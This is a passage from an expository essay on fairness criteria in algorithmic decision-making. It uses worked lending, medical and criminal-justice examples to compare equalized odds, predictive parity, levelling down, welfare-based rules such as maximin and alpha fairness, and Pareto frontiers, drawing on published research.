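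Equalized odds does take defaulters into account. Under the regulator's cut-off of 0.7, defaulters lose 5.3 each on average in group A and 3.3 in group B, because the lender accepts a larger share of them in A. Oddly, the lender could meet the criterion's requirement for defaulters by making more bad loans in group B, until it harmed the same share of defaulters in both groups.

The requirement that both groups share one utility table can also fail. For example, among people who would repay, acceptance may have a utility of 10 in both groups, while refusal has a utility of 0 in group A and −2 in group B. A lender that accepts half of these people in each group satisfies equal opportunity, but their average utility is 5 in A and 4 in B. The lender would have to accept about 58 per cent of them in group B to raise that group's average to 5.

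Some ideas of fairness don't fit the framework. Baumann and colleagues mention a version of envy-freeness in which each group must prefer the decisions it receives to those it would have received as the other group, which compares a group with itself under a different rule. In the lending example, accepting 40 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B gives both an average utility of 3.2. But if the lender applied group B's cut-off of 0.7 to group A, group A's average would be 4.8, so group A would envy group B even though their utilities are equal.

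### Can a decision give someone a moral claim?

Predictive parity assumes that accepted people have a claim that rejected people lack, which is harder to defend than the other assumptions. A lender ought to be able to use a claim differentiator to work out what it owes applicants before it decides. But if acceptance is the differentiator, the lender can remove an applicant's claim by rejecting her.

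Suppose the lender accepts all 40 of the safest applicants in group A but only one of the 20 in group B. Everyone accepted has a 0.9 chance of repaying and an expected utility of 8, so predictive parity holds in expectation. The other 19 safe applicants in group B have an obvious complaint, but they are left out because predictive parity covers only accepted applicants.

Acceptance can create claims of a different kind. A hospital owes its patients care that it doesn't owe to strangers, and a borrower can reasonably demand that her bank not lend her money that will probably ruin her. That demand is met if her own chance of repaying is good enough, whatever her group's average. Under the regulator's cut-off, the groups' repayment rates differ slightly, but every borrower's chance of repaying is above the applicants' threshold of 0.5, so no borrower seems to have grounds for complaint.

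Using a risk score as the claim differentiator gives a form of calibration if the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0. The score is an improvement because it comes before the decision, but the decision-maker usually produces it. The lender that gave everyone in group B a score of 0.58 had calibrated scores, but it still refused the group's safest applicants because it had not looked at their records.

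So predictive parity makes more sense as evidence than as a rule for distributing benefits. A difference in success rates may indicate that a decision-maker holds one group to a higher standard, subject to the problems with outcome tests. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) also finds that the criterion has limited usefulness. It uses a measure of welfare in which a parameter, alpha, sets how much priority the worse-off receive. A higher alpha may require a lower success rate among the accepted members of the protected group. Likewise, in the lending example, the rule that closes the utility gap has repayment rates of 90 per cent in A and 77 per cent in B.

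### A drug that not everyone should take

Baumann and colleagues use an invented cancer drug to show the danger of a wrong utility table. The drug cures the cancer, but some patients develop side effects that need further treatment. The good state is having no side effects. Over the next year, a treated patient loses nothing if she has no side effects and the equivalent of 0.8 years of healthy life if she has them. An untreated patient loses 0.4 years whether or not the drug would have given her side effects.

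| | No side effects | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0 | −0.8 |
| Not treated | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Here b and c are both 0.4, so treatment is worthwhile only for patients with a chance above 0.5 of avoiding side effects. The hospital, which pays for both treatments, happens to use the same cut-off. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects, so fewer of them get the drug.

One could argue that treatment rates should be equal because a patient's risk of side effects doesn't make her less deserving of a life without cancer. Baumann and colleagues accept that moral premise, and so use no claim differentiator. But they reject the assumption that the drug is good for everyone who gets it.

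For example, suppose each group has 100 patients, and each patient has either a 0.8 or a 0.3 chance of avoiding side effects. In the majority, 60 patients have the higher chance, and in the minority 30 do. A patient with the higher chance gains 0.24 years on average from treatment, and one with the lower chance loses 0.16 years.

| Rule | Majority patients treated | Minority patients treated | Healthy years gained, majority | Healthy years gained, minority |
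|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat above 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Equal rates at 60% | 60 | 60 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| Equal rates at 45% | 45 | 45 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Equal rates at 30% | 30 | 30 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

No equal rate in the table makes the minority better off than it was under the hospital's original rule. At 60 per cent the minority loses two thirds of its gain, and at 45 per cent both groups lose.

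Equal rates do harm here because the hospital was already treating every patient who could expect to benefit. The lender sets a stricter threshold than its applicants would, so accepting 40 per cent of each group raised group B's average utility from 1.6 to 2.4.

The result also depends on counting only one year. If a patient's side effects end after that year, she is well in the second, while an untreated patient who survives still has cancer. If the second year lowers the untreated patient's utility by another 0.4, her total is −0.8, the same as for treatment with side effects. The threshold then falls to 0, and raising the minority's treatment rate would help the minority.

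### What happens to credit scores after a loan

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied the same problem using American credit scores. In their model, a borrower's score rises if she repays, falls if she defaults, and stays the same if she is refused a loan. They judge a lending rule by the average change in each group's scores. A rule causes "active harm" if a group's average falls, and "relative harm" if the group does worse than it would under a bank that simply maximised its profit.

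For their simulations they assume that repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. This is another utility table for the applicant, with a threshold of 150/225, or about 0.67. In the lending example, a loan is then worth +52.5 points on average to someone with a 0.9 chance of repaying, +7.5 at a chance of 0.7, and −82.5 at 0.3. If the lender accepts group B's applicants from the safest down, the group's average score changes as follows:

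| Acceptance rate in B | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20% (lender's own threshold) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | +13.5 |
| 80% | −3 |
| 100% | −19.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these changes the outcome curve. Group B does better than under profit maximisation when its acceptance rate is between 20 and about 64 per cent. Above that it suffers relative harm, and above about 76 per cent it suffers active harm.

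In this model, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score if its threshold is higher than the applicants', because everyone it accepts can expect to gain. A bank bound by a fairness criterion chooses the most profitable rule that satisfies it, and its choice depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants in group A had a 0.9 chance of repaying, and A were more than five times as large as B. Under acceptance parity, the bank would lose less by making bad loans in B than by turning away good customers in A. It would accept 80 per cent of both groups, and group B's average score would fall by 3 points.

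Equal opportunity can lead to too many loans in the same way, but in some settings it is safer than acceptance parity. Liu and colleagues prove this for two groups whose score distributions are the same except that one is shifted down by a fixed amount. They assume that the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, and that lending to everyone above the lower group's average would raise that group's scores. For some group sizes, acceptance parity then causes active harm while equal opportunity brings improvement, but in other settings the reverse happens.

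Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose that 30 of group B's applicants each had a 0.9 chance of repaying and the other 70 each had a 0.1 chance. The lender would accept the 30, and so lend to 27 of the 34 who would repay, or 79 per cent. In group A it lends to only 36 of the 70 who would repay, or 51 per cent. If the groups are equally large, the cheapest way to equalise these rates is to refuse about 11 of the 30 applicants in group B who are likely to repay. Liu and colleagues trace this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

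They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with repayment records for white and Black borrowers. When the bank lost four times as much from a default as it gained from a repaid loan, acceptance parity lowered the average score of the Black group. Equal opportunity changed the scores by about as much as profit maximisation did. When the bank lost ten times as much, no criterion caused active harm. At that ratio, the bank's threshold is 0.91, so it rejects many people who would gain from a loan.

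The scores and repayment rates in this study are real, but the gain of 75 and the loss of 150 are assumptions. With a gain of 150, accepting 80 per cent of group B would raise its average score by 36 points instead of lowering it by 3. Borrowers also care about more than their credit scores, and a loan that pays for an operation may be worth taking even if the borrower defaults. The study shows that acceptance parity could plausibly backfire, not that it has. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also reports cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness make certain subgroups significantly worse off.

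The case for the criteria is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. Liu and colleagues show that such a bank lends too little to that group, so a fairness criterion can help more. For example, the lender that underestimated everyone in group B by 0.12 refused the whole group. If the two groups are the same size, acceptance parity would lead it to accept 20 applicants from each, which would raise group B's scores by 10.5 points on average, but group A would lose 20 good loans.

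Liu and colleagues also suggest directly maximizing the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on lost profit. In the lending example, a lender willing to give up 20 in profit can lend to the 40 group B applicants with a 0.7 chance of repaying. A higher limit would not change the lender's decisions, because the next loans would lower the group's average score.

### Work since 2018

Several researchers have taken up this last suggestion. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes how to train a model that is as accurate as possible while keeping its delayed impact within set limits. The method avoids having to choose among the usual criteria, but it needs a measure of how past decisions affected each person. *First-See-Then-Design* measures fairness in utilities and shows the people involved every policy that can't be improved for one side without making it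 worse for the other. They then choose which policy to use.

The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) classes the study by Liu and colleagues as a one-step feedback model, because the study follows the population through a single round of decisions. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask what happens when the same people come back with their new scores and face the same rule. Accepting an applicant just below the threshold costs the lender little. If she repays, she becomes a better customer, and if she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time. A more generous rule might therefore turn out better for both the lender and the applicants.

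They tested this on similar credit data, with a default costing the lender five times what a repaid loan earns. Each rule minimised a weighted mixture of the lender's loss and the rejection rate of the worse-off group, with a weight between 0 and 1 on the rejection rate. With the same 75 and 150 points as before, every weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice, because some higher weight was better for one side and no worse for the other. If repayment added 150 points instead of 75, this cutoff rose to 0.27.

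The advantage disappeared when the lender aimed to make the two groups' rejection rates equal. It then also refused more white applicants, who were the majority, and lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues compare the lender's results only after the scores have changed, leaving out what it lost on the extra loans in the first round. A lender that added up both rounds might still prefer the stricter rule.

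Their measure of fairness also assumes the same utility table as acceptance parity, since it treats every rejection as equally bad for the applicant. They consider a version that counts only rejections of people who would repay, but note that it can perversely make a stricter rule appear fairer. This can happen if rejections damage people's prospects more than defaults do, because the people rejected become less likely to repay and no longer count as wrongly rejected.

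The lender's own figures can improve for an equally bad reason. In one simulation, scores fell by 150 points after a default and never rose. Putting more weight on fairness led to more loans for Black applicants, more defaults and lower chances of repayment. In the second round, a lender that counted only the profits and losses on its loans did not do better, but one that also counted mistaken refusals as losses did, because more of the people it now refused would have defaulted.

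## Should groups fare equally, or should the worse-off group fare as well as possible?

Suppose the government guarantees part of every loan, so that a default costs the lender 1.5 instead of 4. The lender's threshold falls to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, so it now makes the best decision for each applicant. Group A's average utility rises to 4.8 and group B's to 3.2, but the gap is still 1.6.

Someone who thinks that groups should fare equally will call this unfair. Someone who thinks that the worse-off group should fare as well as possible will not, because no lending rule could give group B more than 3.2. The usual fairness criteria all assume equality, but Baumann and colleagues point out that philosophers have defended other distribution rules as well. They write four of them as conditions on the groups' average utilities, here called E(A) and E(B):

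| Distribution rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equality | E(A) = E(B) |
| Maximin | The smaller of E(A) and E(B) is as large as any decision rule can make it |
| Priority to the worse-off | k × (the smaller average) + (the larger average) is as large as possible, with k greater than 1 |
| Sufficiency | E(A) and E(B) are both at least t |

Sufficiency in this sense is unrelated to the statistical criterion of the same name.

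The case for equality is that if two groups have equal claims, a difference in what they get needs a reason, and race or sex is not one. Maximin, which makes the worse-off group fare as well as possible, comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off. Under maximin, group B already does as well as it could under any arrangement, so taking something from group A would not help B. But Rawls meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society, and applying it to one bank's loans needs a further argument. People who favour priority think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, but that benefits to the better-off still count. Defenders of sufficiency think that people should have enough, and that differences above that level are not unjust.

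The four rules favor different decisions when loans are scarce. Suppose a lender has money for only 60 loans. If it lends to the 60 safest applicants, the averages are 3.2 for group A and 1.6 for group B. Moving one of these loans from group A to an applicant in group B with a 0.7 chance of repaying lowers A's total by 8 and raises B's by 4.

| Aim | Loans moved to B | Average in A | Average in B | Total gain |
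|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 480 |
| Priority, k = 1.5 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 480 |
| Sufficiency, t = 2 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 440 |
| Priority, k = 3 | 13 | 2.16 | 2.12 | 428 |
| Maximin | 13 | 2.16 | 2.12 | 428 |

Priority supports moving loans only if k is greater than 2, since B gains half of what A loses. About 13 loans would also satisfy equality, but 20 loans in each group, or none at all, would satisfy it just as well.

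Sufficiency depends on where the minimum, t, is set. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so a minimum of 2 means nothing until someone explains what a person at that level has or lacks. A group's average can also reach the minimum while most of its members are below it. In the table, for example, 70 of group B's 100 applicants have no loan when the group's average is 2.0.

### Levelling down

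With the government guarantee, the lender could afford more loans in group B, but any further loan there would probably harm the borrower. The lender can therefore reach equality only by bringing group A down to 3.2. It loses least by refusing the 40 applicants in A with a 0.7 chance. Those applicants lose 4 each, the lender's expected total falls from 65 to 55, and nobody in group B gains.

This is levelling down, and philosophers have long used such cases to argue against equality as a distribution rule. Maximin lets the lender keep its current rule, but it also permits the levelled-down one, because the lower average is 3.2 under both. Priority still gives group A's utility some weight, so it excludes the levelled-down rule.

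Baumann and colleagues also suggest keeping equality but adding a floor for each group, set at what the group would get without a fairness requirement. The floors make levelling down impossible. But with the guarantee, the floors are 4.8 and 3.2, and no rule can meet both and also make the groups equal. Anyone who adopts this combination needs a second rule for such cases, and maximin is an obvious candidate.

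Levelling down can happen in trained models as well as in philosophers' examples. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) study how tightening a fairness constraint affects the model they train under it. They use a support vector machine, which separates the people to accept from the people to reject with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The constraint limits the difference between two groups to a tolerance ε, and they measure each group's welfare by how many of its members the model accepts.

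They prove that, from any solution with some tolerance left, there is a way to tighten the constraint so that neither group gains and at least one may lose. From some solutions, tightening makes both groups worse off. Tightening a constraint that affects the solution also always increases the model's loss, so in these cases no one benefits. They demonstrate the effect on US census data on income. They conclude that always preferring the "more fair" model conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which we should prefer an option that is better for some people and worse for no one.

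These proofs show that harmful tightenings exist, but not how often a regulator would run into one. Counting acceptances also assumes that acceptance is good for everyone. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) drops that assumption. It distinguishes the utilities a regulator assumes from those people actually have, and warns that a mismatch can make a fairness constraint harm the disadvantaged group. It also gives a condition for the constraint to help, which is that the same group is disadvantaged under both sets of utilities. This result must depend on other features of the model, since the minority in the invented cancer drug example was worse off under both sets of utilities, but raising its treatment rate still harmed it.

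### What an egalitarian can reply

An egalitarian can agree that the lender should not refuse those 40 applicants, because equality may be one value among several and here the loss to group A outweighs it. She only has to claim that the levelled-down result is better in one respect. Critics answer that nothing can be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. But their principle is not obviously true, since many people think it is bad for a swindler to end up richer than his victims, even when taking his money would help no one.

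She can also question the utilities. If both groups bid for the same houses, group A's extra loans push up prices and hurt group B. Refusing some of those loans would then benefit B, so it would not be levelling down. Whether this happens depends on the facts, and we can't tell from a utility table that ignores other people's loans.

Another reply is that the options are not fixed. Group B's average can't exceed 3.2 because the lender can't tell which 12 of the 40 riskiest applicants would repay. If it could, lending to those 12 as well would raise the average to 4.4. Baumann and colleagues mention the suggestion that a decision-maker should collect better data instead of making a group worse off, but they answer that inequalities in society persist in better data too, so collecting it doesn't guarantee equality. Still, a requirement of equality gives the lender a motive to try, which a lender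 that already satisfies maximin lacks. Levelling down costs the lender 10, so it would pay up to that amount for information or advice that closed the gap in some other way.

These replies support treating a gap as a reason to look for improvements. They don't support refusing the 40 loans if the search fails.

### Choosing without knowing one's group

Economists usually compare distributions with a social welfare function, which turns everyone's utilities into a single number that a planner maximises. The simplest one adds the utilities up, as Jeremy Bentham's followers would. Others give each person a weight. Hu and Chen also work backwards from a set of decisions to the weights that would make it the best one. Su did the same with a college's utilities, but Hu and Chen's weights apply to the people being accepted or rejected.

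The lender with money for 60 loans moved 40 of them from group A to group B by giving B a large bonus. Group A lost twice as much utility as B gained, so a planner who approved of the change would have to count each unit of utility in B at least twice as much as a unit in A. Hu and Chen's formula makes the weights inversely proportional to the gains. For a yes-or-no decision, such weights make every loan equally valuable to the planner, so the planner would approve any choice of 60 applicants. The requirement that B count at least twice as much as A is more informative, because it depends on whom the lender chose.

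A planner needs a reason for the weights. Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society, and argued that they would choose maximin. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, by Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, applies this idea to automated decisions. Someone who could turn out to be any of the applicants faces a gamble, and if she dislikes risk, she will accept a lower average outcome in return for less variation. The paper builds this aversion to risk into a family of welfare measures that a developer can use as a constraint when training a model. In its experiments, requiring a minimum level of welfare often limited inequality between individuals, but there were trade-offs with accuracy and with measures of discrimination between groups.

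The lending example suggests why fairness between groups may not follow from the veil of ignorance. With money for 60 loans, lending to the safest applicants gives 60 people an expected gain of 8. Moving 13 of the loans to group B gives 47 people an expected gain of 8 and 13 people an expected gain of 4. A person who didn't know which applicant she was would prefer the first rule, however cautious she was, because the second gives loans to the same number of people but some of those loans are worth less. She would choose the second, more equal rule only if she expected to receive her group's average, or if being in group B made people worse off in other ways.

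Maximin also gives different results for individuals and for groups. If the lender refuses everyone with a 0.3 chance, the worst-off individuals have an expected utility of 0 whether the lender's threshold is 0.8 or 0.6. Maximin therefore ranks the two thresholds equally when applied to individuals, although the lower one doubles group B's average.

Chen, Hooker and Leben start from groups that are unequal before any decision in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*. They use a welfare function called alpha fairness. If u is a person's utility, the planner maximises the sum over all people of

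u^(1 − α)/(1 − α)

or, when α is 1, the sum of log(u). At α = 0 this is total utility. As α grows, the planner cares more about people with low utility, and in the limit the function becomes maximin. The case α = 1 is called proportional fairness, and Chen and colleagues note that it is the most widely defended and applied version. It coincides with the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining problems.

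For example, suppose that people in group A have a utility of 24 without a loan and people in group B have 10. With α = 1, the planner compares proportional changes in utility. A loan worth 8 raises the utility of someone in A from 24 to 32, or by 33 per cent. A loan worth 4 raises that of someone in B from 10 to 14, or by 40 per cent, so she prefers to lend to B. With α = 0, she would prefer to lend to A.

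The function is defined only for positive utilities, and Chen and colleagues allow adding a constant to everyone's utility to make them positive. This doesn't affect which decision maximizes total utility, but it can change which one proportional fairness favours. If we add 20 to everyone's utility in the example, the loan to A brings an 18 per cent rise and the loan to B a 13 per cent rise, so the planner's preference switches from B to A. Anyone who uses alpha fairness therefore has to justify the zero point of the utility scale as well as the value of α.

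### When alpha fairness agrees with the usual criteria

Chen and colleagues then ask which values of α would lead a planner to each parity criterion. In their model, a selector has a fixed number of places for a protected group and everyone else. The protected group starts from a lower utility, and the gains from selection are spread evenly over a range in each group. They compare three situations:

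| Situation | Gains from selection, protected group | Gains from selection, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Protected applicants gain somewhat less, as in some job interviews | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Some protected applicants gain more than anyone else, as in university admissions | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Selection harms many protected applicants, as with mortgages that end in eviction | −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

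When the selector has places for 60 per cent of applicants and protected applicants gain somewhat less from acceptance, acceptance parity is best at α = 0.83. The last person accepted from the protected group then gains 0.52, the last from the other group gains 0.9, and the planner values the two gains equally. At α = 1, which is proportional fairness, she would accept a larger share of the protected group than of the other. Chen and colleagues find that this is typical, so someone who accepts proportional fairness should often think equal acceptance rates give the protected group too little.

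The exception is the situation where selection harms many people. Only two thirds of the protected group gain from selection in that case, so the planner never accepts more than two thirds of them. If there are places for 80 per cent of applicants, acceptance parity would require accepting people whom selection harms, so the planner would not choose it at any value of α.

Equal opportunity, which the paper calls equalized odds, generally corresponds to a smaller α than acceptance parity when there are fewer places than qualified people. When there are exactly as many places as qualified people, satisfying equal opportunity requires accepting exactly the qualified applicants, which leaves no room to adjust the result in the worse-off group's favour. Predictive parity is no more demanding when places are scarce, because nearly everyone accepted in either group is then qualified and the criterion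 holds almost automatically.

These conclusions about equal opportunity and predictive parity assume that the selector accepts qualified people before unqualified ones within each group. A lender can't do this, because even its safest applicants sometimes default. In the lending example, a lender that accepts the same number of people as would repay still rejects some who would repay and accepts some who will default. The results about acceptance parity don't need this assumption, and they give better grounds for choosing a criterion.

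### What the lender gives up

Without the guarantee, the lender's own threshold is 0.8 and its expected total is 30. Any change to help group B reduces that total, but how much depends on what a regulator asks for:

| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Average in A | Average in B | Lender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's threshold | 40 | 20 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 30 |
| Equal acceptance at 40% | 40 | 40 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 20 |
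| Equal acceptance at 20% | 20 | 20 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Equal utility by raising B | 40 | 60 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |

Equal acceptance costs the lender 10 at any common rate between 20 and 40 per cent. Each extra percentage point adds one safe borrower in group A, who is worth 0.5 to the lender, and one borrower in group B with a 0.7 chance of repaying, who costs it 0.5. The lender therefore has no reason to choose the higher rate, although both groups prefer it. If a default cost the lender slightly more than 4, it would choose 20 per cent, and the regulator would have halved group A's loans without adding any in group B.

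A requirement of equal utility has the same weakness. The lender can meet it by raising group B to 3.2, which leaves a profit of 10, or by refusing 20 of the safest applicants in A, which leaves a profit of 20. A lender that wants to keep as much profit as possible will level down rather than up. Maximin prevents this because it requires giving B its full 3.2, and equality with a floor for each group also prevents it. The regulator has to be willing to impose the higher cost, which is 20 to the lender for a gain of 160 to the applicants in B.

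A regulator could also choose a compromise. The Pareto frontier is the set of decision rules that no other rule beats on one measure without doing worse on another. If the measures are the lender's total and the utility gap, the frontier in this example runs from a total of 30 with a gap of 1.6 to a total of 20 with no gap. The lender moves along it by refusing group A's safest applicants, and each refusal lowers the total by 0.5 and narrows the gap by 0.08. If the second measure is instead the worse-off group's average, the lender moves along the frontier by making extra loans in group B, each of which lowers the total by 0.5 and raises the group's average by 0.04.

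Wilms and Heitz describe the general shape of such frontiers when fairness is any single score calculated from the groups' average utilities, whether it represents equality, maximin, priority or sufficiency. They prove that every rule on the frontier uses a threshold for each group. Surprisingly, the threshold may be an upper limit, so that the decision-maker accepts the people with the lowest chances and rejects those with the highest.

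### Refusing the safest applicants

The lender with collateral, which loses only 0.25 from a default, shows how this can happen. It lends to all 200 applicants. Its expected gain is 0.875 on a loan to someone with a 0.9 chance of repaying, 0.625 at a chance of 0.7 and 0.125 at 0.3. Some of its options are these:

| Rule | Average in A | Average in B | Lender's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 4.0 | 1.6 | 110 |
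| Maximin: refuse B's 40 riskiest | 4.0 | 3.2 | 105 |
| Equality: also refuse everyone in A below 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 77.5 |
| Equality: also refuse a random fifth of A | 3.2 | 3.2 | 92.5 |
| Equality: also refuse 10 of A's 40 safest | 3.2 | 3.2 | 96.25 |

The last rule is the most profitable way to reach equality. The lender has to reduce group A's average by 0.8, and it can do so with few refusals by turning down the people who would gain most from a loan. It keeps lending to A's 20 riskiest applicants because those loans bring in a little money and pull the group's average down.

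Wilms and Heitz's proof uses exchanges that leave a group's average unchanged. The randomly refused fifth consists, on average, of 8 applicants with a 0.9 chance of repaying, 8 with a 0.7 chance and 4 with a 0.3 chance. If the lender instead accepts the 8 with a 0.7 chance and the 4 with a 0.3 chance, group A's total rises by 32 − 16 = 16. Refusing two more of the applicants with a 0.9 chance cancels this rise. The lender gains 5 + 0.5 − 1.75 = 3.75 overall, so the lottery was not on the frontier. Such exchanges remain possible until the group has a single threshold, upper or lower.

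Such upper thresholds can appear only if acceptance helps some people and harms others. If fairness means equal acceptance rates, every acceptance counts as a benefit, and ordinary thresholds are always best. In an invented population where the decision-maker's threshold was 0.33 and the subjects' was 0.5, Wilms and Heitz found that ordinary thresholds were best until the gap had narrowed to about 0.18. Narrowing it further meant favouring the people with the lowest chances in one group. They note that the subjects' utilities could be those of a treatment that saves the sick and harms the healthy.

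"Pareto-optimal" is a misleading name for some of these rules, because the two measures are the lender's utility and a fairness score, and the people in the groups count only through that score. In the table, maximin is better than the last rule for the lender and for group A, and just as good for group B, yet the last rule is still Pareto-optimal if the score is the utility gap. Maximin isn't ideal either, since it gives harmful loans to A's 20 riskiest applicants. Rejecting those applicants would lower the lender's utility by 2.5 and raise group A's average to 4.8, but maximin gives no reason to do so, because A is not the worse-off group.

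Wilms and Heitz see a use for the frontier in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether a company could have reached its goal with less inequality. The frontier can be found from the distribution of chances in each group, without building a better model. They also compared the frontier with the results of an existing training method on census income data. That method had no access to group membership, yet it roughly applied a different threshold to each group, apparently by using features that correlate with membership. Banning the use of group membership may therefore not prevent group-specific thresholds.

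### Trying out the trade-offs on data

*First-See-Then-Design*, by Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, calculates frontiers for five datasets, two invented and three about German loans, consumer credit and hospital patients with sepsis. It compares ordinary thresholds with randomised rules, in which the chance of acceptance rises gradually with a person's score. It measures fairness by either the gap between two groups or the worse-off group's average.

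On the German data, with separate thresholds for men and women, the lender kept about 98 per cent of its maximum utility under maximin, but less than 75 per cent under full equality between the groups. The lender with collateral kept 95 per cent under maximin and 70 per cent under equality with ordinary thresholds.

The resemblance probably arises because a default in the German experiment costs the lender only 1 per cent of the loan. On a one-year loan at 10 per cent interest, the lender would gain by accepting anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. The applicants' utilities are still +10, −5, −1 and 0, which put their threshold at 0.31. Helping the worse-off group then largely means refusing people who are likely to default, and those loans earn the lender little. If a lender loses most of its money in a default, helping that group can instead mean making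 loans that lose money. In the original lending example, maximin reduces the lender's profit by two thirds. The German experiment therefore doesn't show that maximin costs lenders little in general.

Randomising helped mainly when the goal was equality. Gupta and colleagues compare whole frontiers by measuring how much of the area between the worst and best results each type of rule covers. On new cases from the German data, separate thresholds covered 63 per cent under equality and 98 per cent under maximin, while separate randomised rules covered 96 and 97 per cent. In the consumer credit data, when the lender had to use the same rule for everyone, randomising raised coverage under equality from 1 to 30 per cent.

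This seems to contradict Wilms and Heitz's proof that randomising is never necessary, but the ordinary thresholds in these experiments always accept the people with the highest scores. In the example with collateral, the lottery also beats that kind of threshold, 92.5 to 77.5, and loses to the upper threshold, which refuses the highest scorers. So the randomised rules in the experiments may be capturing part of what a lender could gain by refusing its safest applicants. A lottery is easier to defend than refusing those applicants outright, though it still denies loans to people in group A without helping anyone in group B.

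The German figures also depend on a model that classified 98 per cent of its training cases correctly but only 72 per cent of new ones. Such a gap usually means the model has partly memorised its training data, so its probabilities may be too extreme. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, although the general pattern held across several datasets.

### Predictive parity and the least promising members

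Predictive parity can produce upper thresholds even when the applicants' utilities are ignored. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz prove that the most profitable way to satisfy it is to set a separate threshold for each group, and that one of these may be an upper threshold. In their example, a bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so its threshold is a 0.3 probability of repayment. The base rate is 0.39 in the disadvantaged group and 0.60 in the advantaged group. With a single threshold, 51 per cent of borrowers in the disadvantaged group repay, compared with 63 per cent in the advantaged group.

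If the groups are equally large, the bank satisfies predictive parity by raising the disadvantaged group's threshold to 0.44 and lowering the other group's to 0.08, so that about 60 per cent of borrowers in each group repay. This makes loans harder to get for the disadvantaged group, which the requirement was presumably meant to help.

If the advantaged group is only a tenth as large as the other, the bank doesn't want to lose so many customers in the large group, so it raises that group's threshold only to 0.37, where 56 per cent of borrowers repay. The small group's repayment rate must then fall to 56 per cent too. Accepting everyone in it would give 60 per cent, which is still too high. So the bank refuses the applicants whose chance of repaying is above 0.84 and lends to all the rest, including those almost certain to default.

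A milder version appears in the COMPAS data on American defendants. When failing to detain a future reoffender counted ten times as much as detaining someone who would not reoffend, the best single threshold was a risk of 0.15. Equalizing reoffending rates among detained people required detaining white defendants above a risk of 0.27 and all others above 0.05. If the non-white group had been much smaller, the best rule with equal rates would have released that group's most dangerous members.

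A regulator could forbid such results by requiring within-group fairness, which Baumann, Hannák and Heitz define as never accepting someone while refusing a member of the same group with a higher chance. For the lender with collateral, this would rule out both the lottery and refusing A's safest applicants, so the lender could achieve equality only with an ordinary threshold. Group A's average would be 3.2 in every case. Its 20 riskiest applicants would avoid loans that harm them, the 40 in the middle would lose loans that help them, and the lender would give up another 18.75.

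## What if the decision changes the outcome, or the outcome is never seen?

The four-cell table assumes that a person is already in the good or the bad state when the decision-maker chooses. For a loan applicant, the state is whether she would repay, and a refusal doesn't change that. But when a judge sends someone to prison, the time there may affect whether she commits another crime.

Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, consider people who will reoffend only if they go to prison. Whatever an algorithm predicts about such a person turns out to be correct, because the judge imprisons her if it predicts that she will reoffend and releases her if it predicts that she won't.

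A judge can therefore have a perfect record while treating two groups very differently. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 offenders. In each group, 40 will never reoffend, 20 will reoffend only if they go to prison, and 40 will reoffend in any case. In group A, the judge imprisons only the 40 who will reoffend in any case. In group B, the judge also imprisons the 20 who will reoffend only if they go to prison. The court's records then look like this:

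| | A, no new crime | A, new crime | B, no new crime | B, new crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Imprisoned | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

If the good state is committing no new crime, the judge has released everyone in the good state and imprisoned everyone in the bad state. The decisions satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The judge can defend the difference in release rates, 60 and 40 per cent, by pointing to an equal difference in base rates, but the base rates differ only because the judge imprisoned 20 people in group B who would have committed no new crime if released.

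### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians deal with such cases by giving each person two potential outcomes, one for each decision. Both are fixed in advance, and the decision settles which of them happens. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, apply this to a judge who detains or releases people before trial. They distinguish four types of arrestee:

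| Type | If released | If detained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
| Backlash | No new crime | New crime |
| Dangerous | New crime | New crime |

With four types and two decisions, there are eight utilities instead of four. The extra utilities can distinguish people whose decisions and outcomes are the same. For example, suppose two borrowers are both insolvent a year after getting a loan, but the first would have been solvent without it and the second would have been insolvent anyway. An ordinary table gives them the same utility. With eight utilities, someone who thinks the lender ruined only the first borrower can give the two borrowers different ones.

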